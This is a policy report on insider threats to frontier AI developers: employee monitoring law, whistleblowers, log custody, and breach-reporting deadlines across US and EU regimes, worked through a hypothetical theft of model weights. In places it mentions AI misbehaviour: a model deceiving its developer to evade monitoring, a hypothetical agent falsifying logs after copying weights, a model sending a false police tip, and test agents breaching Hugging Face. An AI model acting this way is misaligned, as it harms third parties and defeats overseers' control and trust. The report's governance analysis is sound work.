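A false alarm may lead a company to question or suspend an innocent employee. *HBEE* (2026) warns that suspicious-looking behaviour may come from illness, family circumstances, a new role or neurodivergence, and that a person should investigate alerts, with no automatic punishment. It also found in simulation that a detector that relies on colleagues' suspicions may mostly flag innocent people if the real insider adapts. A reporting channel for colleagues is still useful, but companies should treat a report as a reason to look for evidence, not as evidence itself.

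European law allows monitoring but requires employers to justify it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must have a legal ground, tell staff what it records and collect no more than it needs. Consent rarely counts as a ground, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. Employers must usually assess the risks to staff in writing before they begin extensive monitoring. The regulation also restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect someone. This restriction almost certainly covers automatic dismissal, but probably not pausing a file transfer.

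In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and then fired him. The court asked, among other things, whether the company had warned him how far the monitoring would go and whether something less intrusive would have been enough. German works councils, which represent staff, have a say before a company introduces software that can monitor employees. The EU's AI Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour among its high-risk uses. A misuse detector could therefore be legally high-risk even if the AI model it protects is not.

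American employers have much more freedom to monitor staff. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids intercepting messages, but has exceptions for consent and for systems the employer runs, so a clear notice to staff is often enough. New York requires written notice when an employer monitors email or internet use. In California, staff of larger companies can ask what personal data their employer holds about them. Federal labour law forbids employers from spying on staff who are organising a union.

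A developer with offices in San Francisco and Dublin needs either two monitoring systems or one that meets the stricter rules. Using one system may reduce security only slightly, because the European requirement to collect only necessary data and the base-rate calculation both support watching a few sensitive systems closely instead of profiling everyone. This narrower monitoring intrudes on fewer people and raises fewer false alarms.

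Monitoring can also damage trust. Martin and Mercer consider building trust within the organisation one of the purposes of personnel security, with benefits well beyond reducing the number of staff who misuse their access. An engineer who expects every mistake to raise their risk score has a reason to hide mistakes, and the company then loses the chance to fix them early. Telling staff which systems the company monitors, and keeping monitoring data out of performance reviews, should reduce this effect.

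### Whistleblowers

An employee who gathers evidence of wrongdoing looks much like a thief in monitoring data. Both read documents outside their own project, copy files late at night and contact outsiders, so a good detector will flag both. Even without an alert, the company can search its logs for everyone who opened a leaked document.

Several laws protect whistleblowers. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who passes a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law, but not to someone who gives it to a journalist. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks from frontier models, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up confidential reporting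 channels. These laws limit what an employer may do to a whistleblower, but they don't stop a monitoring alert from reaching the employer.

An anonymous reporting form on the company's own network isn't anonymous, because the company logs who opens it. The reporting channel should work from a private phone, and an outside body should run it. The company could also exclude messages to this channel and to regulators from its monitoring. A thief might use the same exception, so the channel needs a size limit. A limit of 20 megabytes would be enough for most documents and far too small for model weights, but a thief could still send a research secret.

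If an alert concerns someone who has recently raised a complaint, people outside that person's chain of command should decide whether to investigate. Otherwise a manager could use a true but trivial alert, such as one about a file copied to the wrong folder, as an excuse to retaliate.

### Who watches the administrators?

The people who run the monitoring system can mute an alert or exempt a friend's account. They can also read what the system collects, which at Uber includes the instructions staff give to AI agents. Recording more to catch insiders therefore gives them another valuable target, and Anthropic's planned central records of critical AI development work will also need protection from insiders.

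Giving a separate team custody of the logs solves much of this problem. One team runs the systems that hold the weights, while another keeps the logs in storage where nobody can change or delete an entry for a fixed period. Neither team can access the other's machines, so a thief needs help from both teams to steal the weights and remove the evidence. Both teams should have to approve muting an alert or adding an exemption. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, so any new permission for an administrator should alert the other team.

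When an analyst looks up a named colleague, the system should also record who searched and why, and a privacy officer should check a sample of these searches. This gives whistleblowers some protection, because the system would record a manager's search for the source of a complaint.

The company can test whether the alarms still work by staging thefts without telling the administrators when. If a staged theft goes unnoticed, either the detector has broken or somebody has turned it off. Canale similarly recommends that the company run simulated attacks every night and compare the results with earlier ones.

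None of this restrains a chief executive who can give orders to both teams. Someone outside the executive's control, such as a board committee with its own auditor, would have to hold a copy of the log fingerprints and receive any alert about senior staff. Delaney and colleagues also propose that developers report insider-risk statistics to regulators confidentially.

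## What do today's laws require after a breach?

A company that finds evidence of a theft in its logs may have to report it to half a dozen authorities or to none, depending on which laws cover the company and how each law defines a reportable incident. A hypothetical theft helps show the differences.

Suppose that on Monday, May 3, 2027, an engineer at a frontier developer copies the weights of the company's best model to a private server. At 9 a.m. on Thursday, May 13, an analyst finds the transfer and confirms that the files left the company. The files contain only weights, and nobody has been harmed. The company is a "large" frontier developer under three American state laws because it used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train the model and has annual revenue above $500 million. It also sells access to the model in the European Union, has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose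 AI, and trades on an American stock exchange.

The example is set in 2027 because two of the state laws take effect on January 1 of that year. Every law discussed here counts its reporting deadline from when the company discovers, believes or decides something, not from the day of the copying, so the engineer's ten-day head start doesn't count against the company.

### California's injury condition

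California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The invented theft does not qualify as one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

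Two of the other kinds of incident don't cover the theft of the weights either. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that something the model does, such as helping to build a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The stolen weights might be worth more than $1 billion, but a person took them, not the model, and the law doesn't treat a fall in the company's share price as property damage. The second is loss of control over a model, which counts only if it causes death or injury.

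The remaining kind of incident does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI agent had copied the weights and falsified the logs to hide the transfer, the company would probably have to report it by May 28, but it does not have to report the same acts by an engineer.

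SB 53 also requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule wouldn't apply even if the company learned that the engineer had sold the weights to people planning an attack. It covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft becomes one only after somebody has died or been injured. A court might avoid this result, since courts must interpret the law liberally, and any sensible company would call the police anyway.

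The injury condition excludes trivial cases. An engineer who opens a weight file an hour after their permission expired has accessed it without authorisation, but a report of that would be of little use to the state. The condition also means that serious thefts need not be reported at the time when a warning would be most useful. The legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "emerging risks", and a stolen frontier model is surely one.

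SB 53's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. The broader definition affects only which employees are protected, because the law covers those responsible for managing the risk of these incidents. It doesn't create a duty to report. The legislature apparently considered property losses from stolen weights and left them out of the reporting duty, though the difference could also be a drafting error.

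The company could still face penalties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. This makes a developer's own commitments legally binding, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff published by the research organisation METR. If the engineer could copy the weights only because the company had skipped a two-person check it had promised, the Attorney General could sue over the broken promise.

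A theft doesn't by itself prove that the company broke its framework. Anthropic, for example, excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard, so a theft by one might not break any of its promises. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

When an incident does qualify, the developer must file a short report giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the report under California's public records law, but officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary without company names. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty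 of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### New York and Illinois

New York nearly had a law that would probably have covered the hypothetical theft. The earlier version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act listed unauthorised access to model weights as an example of a reportable "safety incident", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. No one had to be injured, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. The theft would probably have met that test, because whoever has the weights can train away the model's safety measures. An expired permission on an internal machine probably wouldn't have met it.

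That version never took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced the amendment in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the injury condition. From January 1, 2027, New York will therefore set a shorter deadline than California for reporting the same narrow set of events, and the company in the example will not have to report there either.

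Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The law doesn't specify which applies if the two moments differ, so a company could argue for the later one, but counting from the earlier is safer. The report is exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and its required contents are the same as in California. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

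New York could still widen the duty without a new statute, because the office may make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It isn't clear, though, that this power extends to events outside the statutory definition. On November 17, before the deadline for large developers to register, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the existing law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

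Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same injury condition, so the theft isn't reportable there either. When an incident qualifies, the developer must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred, which removes New York's ambiguity about when the reporting period begins. The report's required contents, its secrecy and the maximum penalties are much the same as in New York. The duty to publish and follow a security framework begins only in 2028, a year after the reporting duty.

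The state deadlines would matter if somebody used the stolen copy to hurt people. Suppose criminals use it in August 2027 to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On August 10, the company gets good evidence that the attackers used its model. It must report to New York and Illinois by August 13 and to California by August 25. If more patients are in immediate danger, all three states require it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

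The company may never get such evidence, though, because the attackers would run the copy on their own machines and nothing would appear in the company's logs. The injury condition makes the duty depend on a fact the developer would struggle to discover.

### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU code of practice treats the theft differently. Kodama and Chen list four deadlines for an initial report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models:

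| What happened | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The second row lists exfiltration and doesn't require an injury. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model is involved, so the invented company has to report by Tuesday, May 18. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, which makes sense if the purpose is to limit further damage, because an early warning about stolen weights might still help somebody prepare, while a death can't be undone.

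The company must explain the chain of events and the root cause, any patterns it noticed while monitoring the model, and what it has done or recommends doing. It can't know all this within five days, so the code also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It isn't obvious when a theft of weights is resolved, because the company can't know that every copy is gone, even after it dismisses the engineer and closes the gap in its network. It might have to send updates for years unless it and the AI Office agree that the incident is resolved. The reports are confidential, and the company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

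Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories to its safety and security chapter. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that has hurt nobody fits this definition only if the loss of a trade secret is serious harm to property, and a developer that hadn't signed the code could argue that it isn't. A signatory would have trouble arguing this after accepting a list that names exfiltration, but nobody has yet tested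 whether the Commission could fine it for ignoring that part of the list.

European fines are much larger than the American ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe as much as $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first failure to report in New York. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

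The EU's AI Act also has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the amount in the American state laws. But the Act doesn't specify whether its duties cover models that a company uses only internally, so the theft of an unreleased model might not be reportable. SB 53 doesn't have this gap, because it applies to developers as soon as they begin training a large enough model.

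### High-risk systems under the AI Act

A separate part of the AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, such as a hospital's triage system or a bank's credit-scoring program. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that someone can later trace a failure. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs record how the system operates but may not show who copied its files, so a company can comply and still have no record of a theft.

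The Act also requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. It mainly addresses tampering, such as poisoned training data, altered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also mentions attacks on confidentiality, which could include theft, but unlike the code, it sets no explicit deadline for reporting exfiltration.

Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They have 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A hospital that notices a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the authority. The maximum fine is the same 3% or €15 million.

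Copying the weights of a credit-scoring program would rarely trigger this duty, because theft alone doesn't cause any of the harms in the Act's definition. But if an insider altered the weights so that the program refused loans to people from one ethnic group, the developer would have to report a breach of fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, banks and makers of medical devices that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

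None of these duties is binding yet, and none would be in force at the time of a theft in May 2027. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

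### Personal data and network security

Conversations with a chatbot often contain personal data. If the engineer had copied them too, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require the company to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, that is, by the morning of Sunday, May 16. The notice must describe the kind of data involved, roughly how many people the breach affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can send details later, and must give reasons if the first notice is late. It must also tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk, which would make the incident public in practice.

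The engineer took only weights, so it is harder to tell whether the theft breached personal data. Models can memorise parts of their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If a thief could plausibly extract facts about real people from the weights, the theft is a personal data breach. The company would then have to notify the authority unless it could show that the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The fine for failing to notify can be up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

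NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, covers organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals, energy companies, cloud services and data centres. Banks mostly report under a separate financial law. An organisation covered by NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification assessing its severity and impact within 72 hours. A final report on the cause and the measures taken is due a month after that notification. The reports go to a national cybersecurity authority or response team, which may inform the public if this would help.

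AI developers aren't on the list as such. But for cloud companies and several other digital services, an implementing regulation classes an incident as significant if it has led, or could lead, to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Model weights are among the most valuable trade secrets a company can have. If selling access to a model counts as a cloud service, which is arguable, the invented company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Friday, May 14, the earliest deadline in the example. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of turnover.

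Tech Jacks Solutions, comparing the reporting deadlines, notes that a data breach has clearer boundaries than an AI safety incident because investigators know what kind of evidence to look for. This is a fair objection to a 72-hour deadline for reporting strange behaviour by a model, but it applies much less to stolen weights, since a company with reliable logs can usually tell which file was taken and when.

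### Investors and critical infrastructure

The US rule most likely to apply to the hypothetical theft is meant to protect shareholders. It requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a developer's best model would almost certainly be material if the company makes most of its money from that model, but it might not be for a conglomerate that earns most of its revenue from advertising.

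The deadline runs from the day the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay after discovery. If it decides on May 13, it has until Wednesday, May 19. The filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would interfere with the response. The filing is public, so the thief can read it too. The company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The SEC can seek penalties for a missed deadline, though there is no fixed fine. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges that included misleading investors about intrusions into its systems.

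California's emergency office could therefore learn of the theft from a filing meant for investors. A privately held developer wouldn't have to make that filing.

A federal rule for critical infrastructure could fill part of this gap. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 but left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. Companies don't have to report under the Act until a final rule takes effect.

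Under the proposal, a covered company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. A substantial loss of confidentiality would count as a substantial incident even if nobody was injured. The proposal covers most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to a large AI developer. The report would describe the incident, the weaknesses the attacker exploited and the effects, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena if the company didn't answer, and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court, but it couldn't issue fines itself.

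### The same theft under each law

In the table's scenario, the company discovers and confirms the theft at 9 a.m. on May 13, 2027, and decides the same day that it is material to investors.

| Law | Is the theft reportable? | Report goes to | Deadline | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No, without death or injury | Office of Emergency Services | None; otherwise 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
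| RAISE Act (New York) | No, without death or injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None; otherwise 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No, without death or injury | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | None; otherwise 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | European AI Office | May 18 | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
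| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No; duties not yet in force | National market surveillance authority | None; later 2 to 15 days | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| GDPR | Only if the weights reveal personal data and put people at risk | Data protection authority | May 16 | Only if the company must warn those affected | 2% of turnover or €10 million |
| NIS2 | Perhaps, if the developer counts as a cloud service | National cybersecurity authority or response team | May 14, then May 16 | Usually not | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million |
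| SEC rule | Yes, if material | SEC | May 19 | Yes | No fixed amount |
| US critical infrastructure rule | Probably, once a final rule is in effect | CISA | 72 hours, as proposed | No | Court enforcement; no fixed fine |

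## What would real-time breach reporting add?

If the developer in the hypothetical theft has signed the EU's code of practice, it has five days to tell the European AI Office. "Real-time" reporting would cut that to hours or minutes. The term covers three designs, which differ mainly in who decides what is worth reporting. With early notice, a person at the company decides and phones an authority. With automatic alerts, the company and the authority agree on a rule beforehand, and software sends a message whenever an event matches it. With a standing feed, the company sends security data all the time and the authority decides what matters.

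### How each design would handle stolen weights

No law described so far requires an automatic alert or a standing feed, so those two columns are a sketch of how each could work.

| | Early notice | Automatic alert | Standing feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff find a theft or have good reason to suspect one | A defined event, such as a large transfer of weights with no approved job | None; the data flows constantly |
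| Content | Company, type of incident, whether it is still going on; fuller reports follow | Time, system, rule and amount of data | Outgoing data volumes, access approvals, log fingerprints |
| Channel | Phone line with staff on duty day and night | Encrypted message from the monitoring system | Permanent data link |
| Recipient | Duty officer with contacts in the police and intelligence agencies | The same duty officer | The authority's own analysts |
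| What the recipient can do in time | Get the server with the copy taken offline; warn other developers | Call the company and check that somebody has noticed | Spot a theft that the company missed or hid |

An automatic alert is most useful when someone at the company would rather not report a breach. The thief may be the administrator who handles the alarms, or an executive may want to wait until after a share sale. The alert would go out before either could stop it. An administrator might still cut the connection to the authority, so the authority should treat a loss of contact as an alert too.

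The nearest thing to a standing feed is in nuclear power. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires a plant to switch on a data link to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an alert or a worse emergency. A newer reactor rule in the eCFR has a similar requirement that extends to equipment damage from hostile action. In both cases the link starts only after staff have declared an emergency. An AI developer could keep a similar link ready to give the authority live data during a serious theft without sending it years of harmless logs, but the link wouldn't reveal a theft that the company had missed.

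### Ortega's incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for early notice. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, if the developer has claimed that its model can't help a non-expert carry out certain attacks on critical infrastructure, and then finds someone using it to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack fails.

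Ortega prefers this to the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on a night shift may not know enough about water treatment to judge what is plausible, but they can compare an event with the claims in a document. This is an advantage, though Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the government could review each safety case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

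The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The notice would briefly describe what happened, its effects and what the developer had done about it. The agency would help contain the damage where necessary. Later it could investigate the cause, with access to the developer's records and the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

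In Ortega's example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to electricity grid staff. The developer blocks the attacker's access and phones the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid operator and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins looking for the cause and finds a new trick that got past the model's safety filter. Developers then have to test their filters against similar tricks before releasing a model.

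The regime covers incidents caused by released models, so it would not cover an engineer who copies weights. Ortega notes that developers could also write these cases for models they use internally. If such a case claimed that nobody could copy the weights without the company noticing, the engineer's theft would clearly be reportable, and so would a failed attempt that got past one of the controls.

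### How fast other industries have to report

Ortega defends the 24-hour limit by comparing it with American rules for other dangerous technologies. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, by the quickest means available. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment. Ortega gives a range of 1 to 24 hours for nuclear plants, depending on the severity of the incident.

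The shortest nuclear reporting deadline is 15 minutes. The table combines deadlines from the eCFR's *Notification of physical security events* and *Cyber security event notifications*.

| Deadline | Examples of what a nuclear site must report |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | It has begun a security response to an actual or imminent attack |
| 1 hour | Someone has stolen nuclear material or tried to; a cyberattack has impaired safety or security functions |
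| 4 hours | An intruder has entered a protected area; staff with access may have started a cyberattack |
| 8 hours | A security failure could let intruders in unnoticed; someone may be planning a cyberattack |

These deadlines apply even if no one is injured. A site must report theft once it has reason to believe that someone has taken material or tried to, and it must report a cyberattack by an insider even if it only suspects one. If the one-hour rule for nuclear material applied to model weights, the hypothetical developer would have to phone by 10 a.m. on May 13, an hour after its analyst found the transfer.

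The nuclear rules have also become more selective. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. Until 2023, sites had to report every kind of physical security event within an hour. NRC's *Enhanced Weapons Firearms Background Checks and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced this with deadlines based on severity, which gave sites more time in most cases, and added a duty to report attacks.

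*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Some governments already require faster reporting. India, for example, has a six-hour reporting duty that covers AI-assisted exploitation, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). But only six of the 27 incident-reporting provisions in that survey set their own deadline in hours or days.

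### Does faster reporting limit the damage?

There is little direct evidence of what real-time breach reporting would add. Ortega lists cases in which governments acted to contain a disaster. American authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. Singapore contained its 2003 outbreak of SARS within 11 weeks. These cases show that governments can act usefully on early information. But they include no comparison between early and late reports, so they can't show how much difference reporting an hour or a day sooner would make.

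The best argument for fast reporting is that it lets other possible victims prepare. The NRC says that prompt reports of hostile action allow it to warn senior officials and other nuclear sites. AI developers could benefit in the same way, because an intelligence service that has recruited an engineer at one company may be trying to recruit someone at another.

A fast report can help contain the stolen copy only for a short time. The company can cut its own network connection sooner than any authority could, but it can't seize a server elsewhere. If the engineer's private server has a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, it can pass on a terabyte of weights in about 2.2 hours. A report within one hour of the copying would leave the authority just over an hour to get the server offline before it finishes sending the first copy. After 24 hours, the server could have sent ten complete copies.

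In the hypothetical theft, however, the company takes ten days to notice. Cutting the reporting deadline from five days to one hour would reduce the time between the theft and the report from about fifteen days to ten, and by then the weights could be anywhere. A short deadline therefore helps much more when a company's monitoring finds a theft within hours.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case with the same problem. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but a requirement to report within an hour of detection would have removed only the last few days.

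### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of whether developers have to report such incidents. *The Courtesy Regime*, by harmoniousdiscourse, dates the intrusion to July 9–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, saying that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it didn't know which model the agent ran on. On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been part of an internal test. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27.

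According to harmoniousdiscourse, OpenAI connected its test to the breach only after Hugging Face had gone public. A reporting deadline that began when the developer discovered its involvement would therefore have started too late to help. Hugging Face might have learned the source of the breach sooner if it had reported to an authority that could immediately ask every frontier developer whether it was running a test that could have caused it. Early notice may sometimes be more useful from victims than from developers.

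*The Courtesy Regime* also argues that no law required either company to say anything. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes the narrower claim that the American state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report. Because nobody had died or been injured, the incident could only have qualified under the category for models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all of that category's conditions, especially the one requiring a materially increased catastrophic risk. California officials agreed that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief. The New York and Illinois laws hadn't taken effect.

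The broader claim is probably wrong about Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act. GovAI says OpenAI did notify the European authorities, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI thought it had to. The European rules were already in force in July, and only the Commission's enforcement powers were still to come, but *The Courtesy Regime* treats the rules themselves as not yet in force.

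In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

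Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance in October. As Hoefer explains, it covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, but the definition of a control incident does not cover an engineer stealing model weights.

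### Objections to rapid reporting

False alarms could overwhelm the authority. Ten developers that each had 50 false alarms a week, as in the earlier example, would send it 500 a week. Automatic alerts are therefore practical only for a few systems, such as those that hold weights, and only when no approved job explains the transfer. Early notice causes fewer problems because someone checks the alert before reporting it. The nuclear rules in the eCFR also let a site retract a mistaken report by phone if it explains why it is doing so.

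Near misses are harder to deal with. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that wider mandatory reporting may burden companies and authorities, especially if a person has to read every report, but it may also reveal harms that look trivial one at a time and become serious in aggregate. GovAI recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. These reports rarely need an immediate response, so developers could send them in monthly batches. Arnold and Llerena similarly favour periodic reports for much of what governments want to know, and rapid reports for a small number of severe incidents.

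A fast report may also be wrong, because the company doesn't yet know what happened. The 15-minute nuclear notice avoids most of this problem because it only has to give the name of the site, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over. The site adds details later, and for most cyberattacks it must send a written report within 60 days. An AI developer's first notice could be just as short. It shouldn't name a suspect, because the thief may have used a colleague's account.

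Arnold and Llerena point out that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets a complicated legal definition until it has investigated. If the law requires a report only after the company has settled this question, many of the incidents it was meant to reveal will go unreported.

A government collection of these reports would be valuable to thieves, because it would show how weights had left each company and which weaknesses remained. Gekker and colleagues warn that any system for sharing incidents would need strong protection. The authority can reduce the risk by keeping technical details out of the first notice and having its inspectors read them at the company. Nuclear rules offer a precedent. If a site's secure phone line fails, it can report on an ordinary line and leave out the classified parts.

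This objection is most serious for a permanent feed. Someone who broke into it could watch every developer's security data at once and see whether anyone had noticed a theft in progress. A permanent feed is hard to justify while that risk remains, especially when a link that the developer switches on in an emergency would provide much of the benefit.

Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helped other developers. Lawyers will therefore want to check every sentence, which takes time and makes the report less informative.

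Protected channels can encourage reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a confidential reporting system for aviation incidents. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, so the reports go to a body that doesn't punish airlines. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of penalty. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly.

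Legal protection for companies that report a breach shouldn't cover the failure that led to it. If a developer skipped a two-person check it had promised, reporting the theft shouldn't excuse that failure. A reasonable compromise would stop courts and regulators from using the report as evidence but let them act on what they learn from other sources. Companies that report late would lose the protection.

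Finally, reporting can distract the people who are trying to stop a theft. The nuclear rules let a site call the local police before it calls the NRC. The NRC can ask for an open phone line, but the site first takes any immediate action needed to defend itself or make the plant safe. A developer could appoint someone outside the response team to make the call. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with the response.

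Duplicate reports are probably a bigger distraction than a short deadline. The NRC doesn't require a separate cyber report if a site has already reported the same event under certain other rules. The hypothetical developer might have to contact four or five authorities, each with its own form. A single form that they all accepted would help the developer's staff more than a few extra days to report.

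### Sharing among developers

A report to the government protects other developers only if somebody passes the warning on. Gekker and colleagues say that attacks and failures at one company often remain unknown to others until they happen again. The experts in their workshop ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the security projects they considered.

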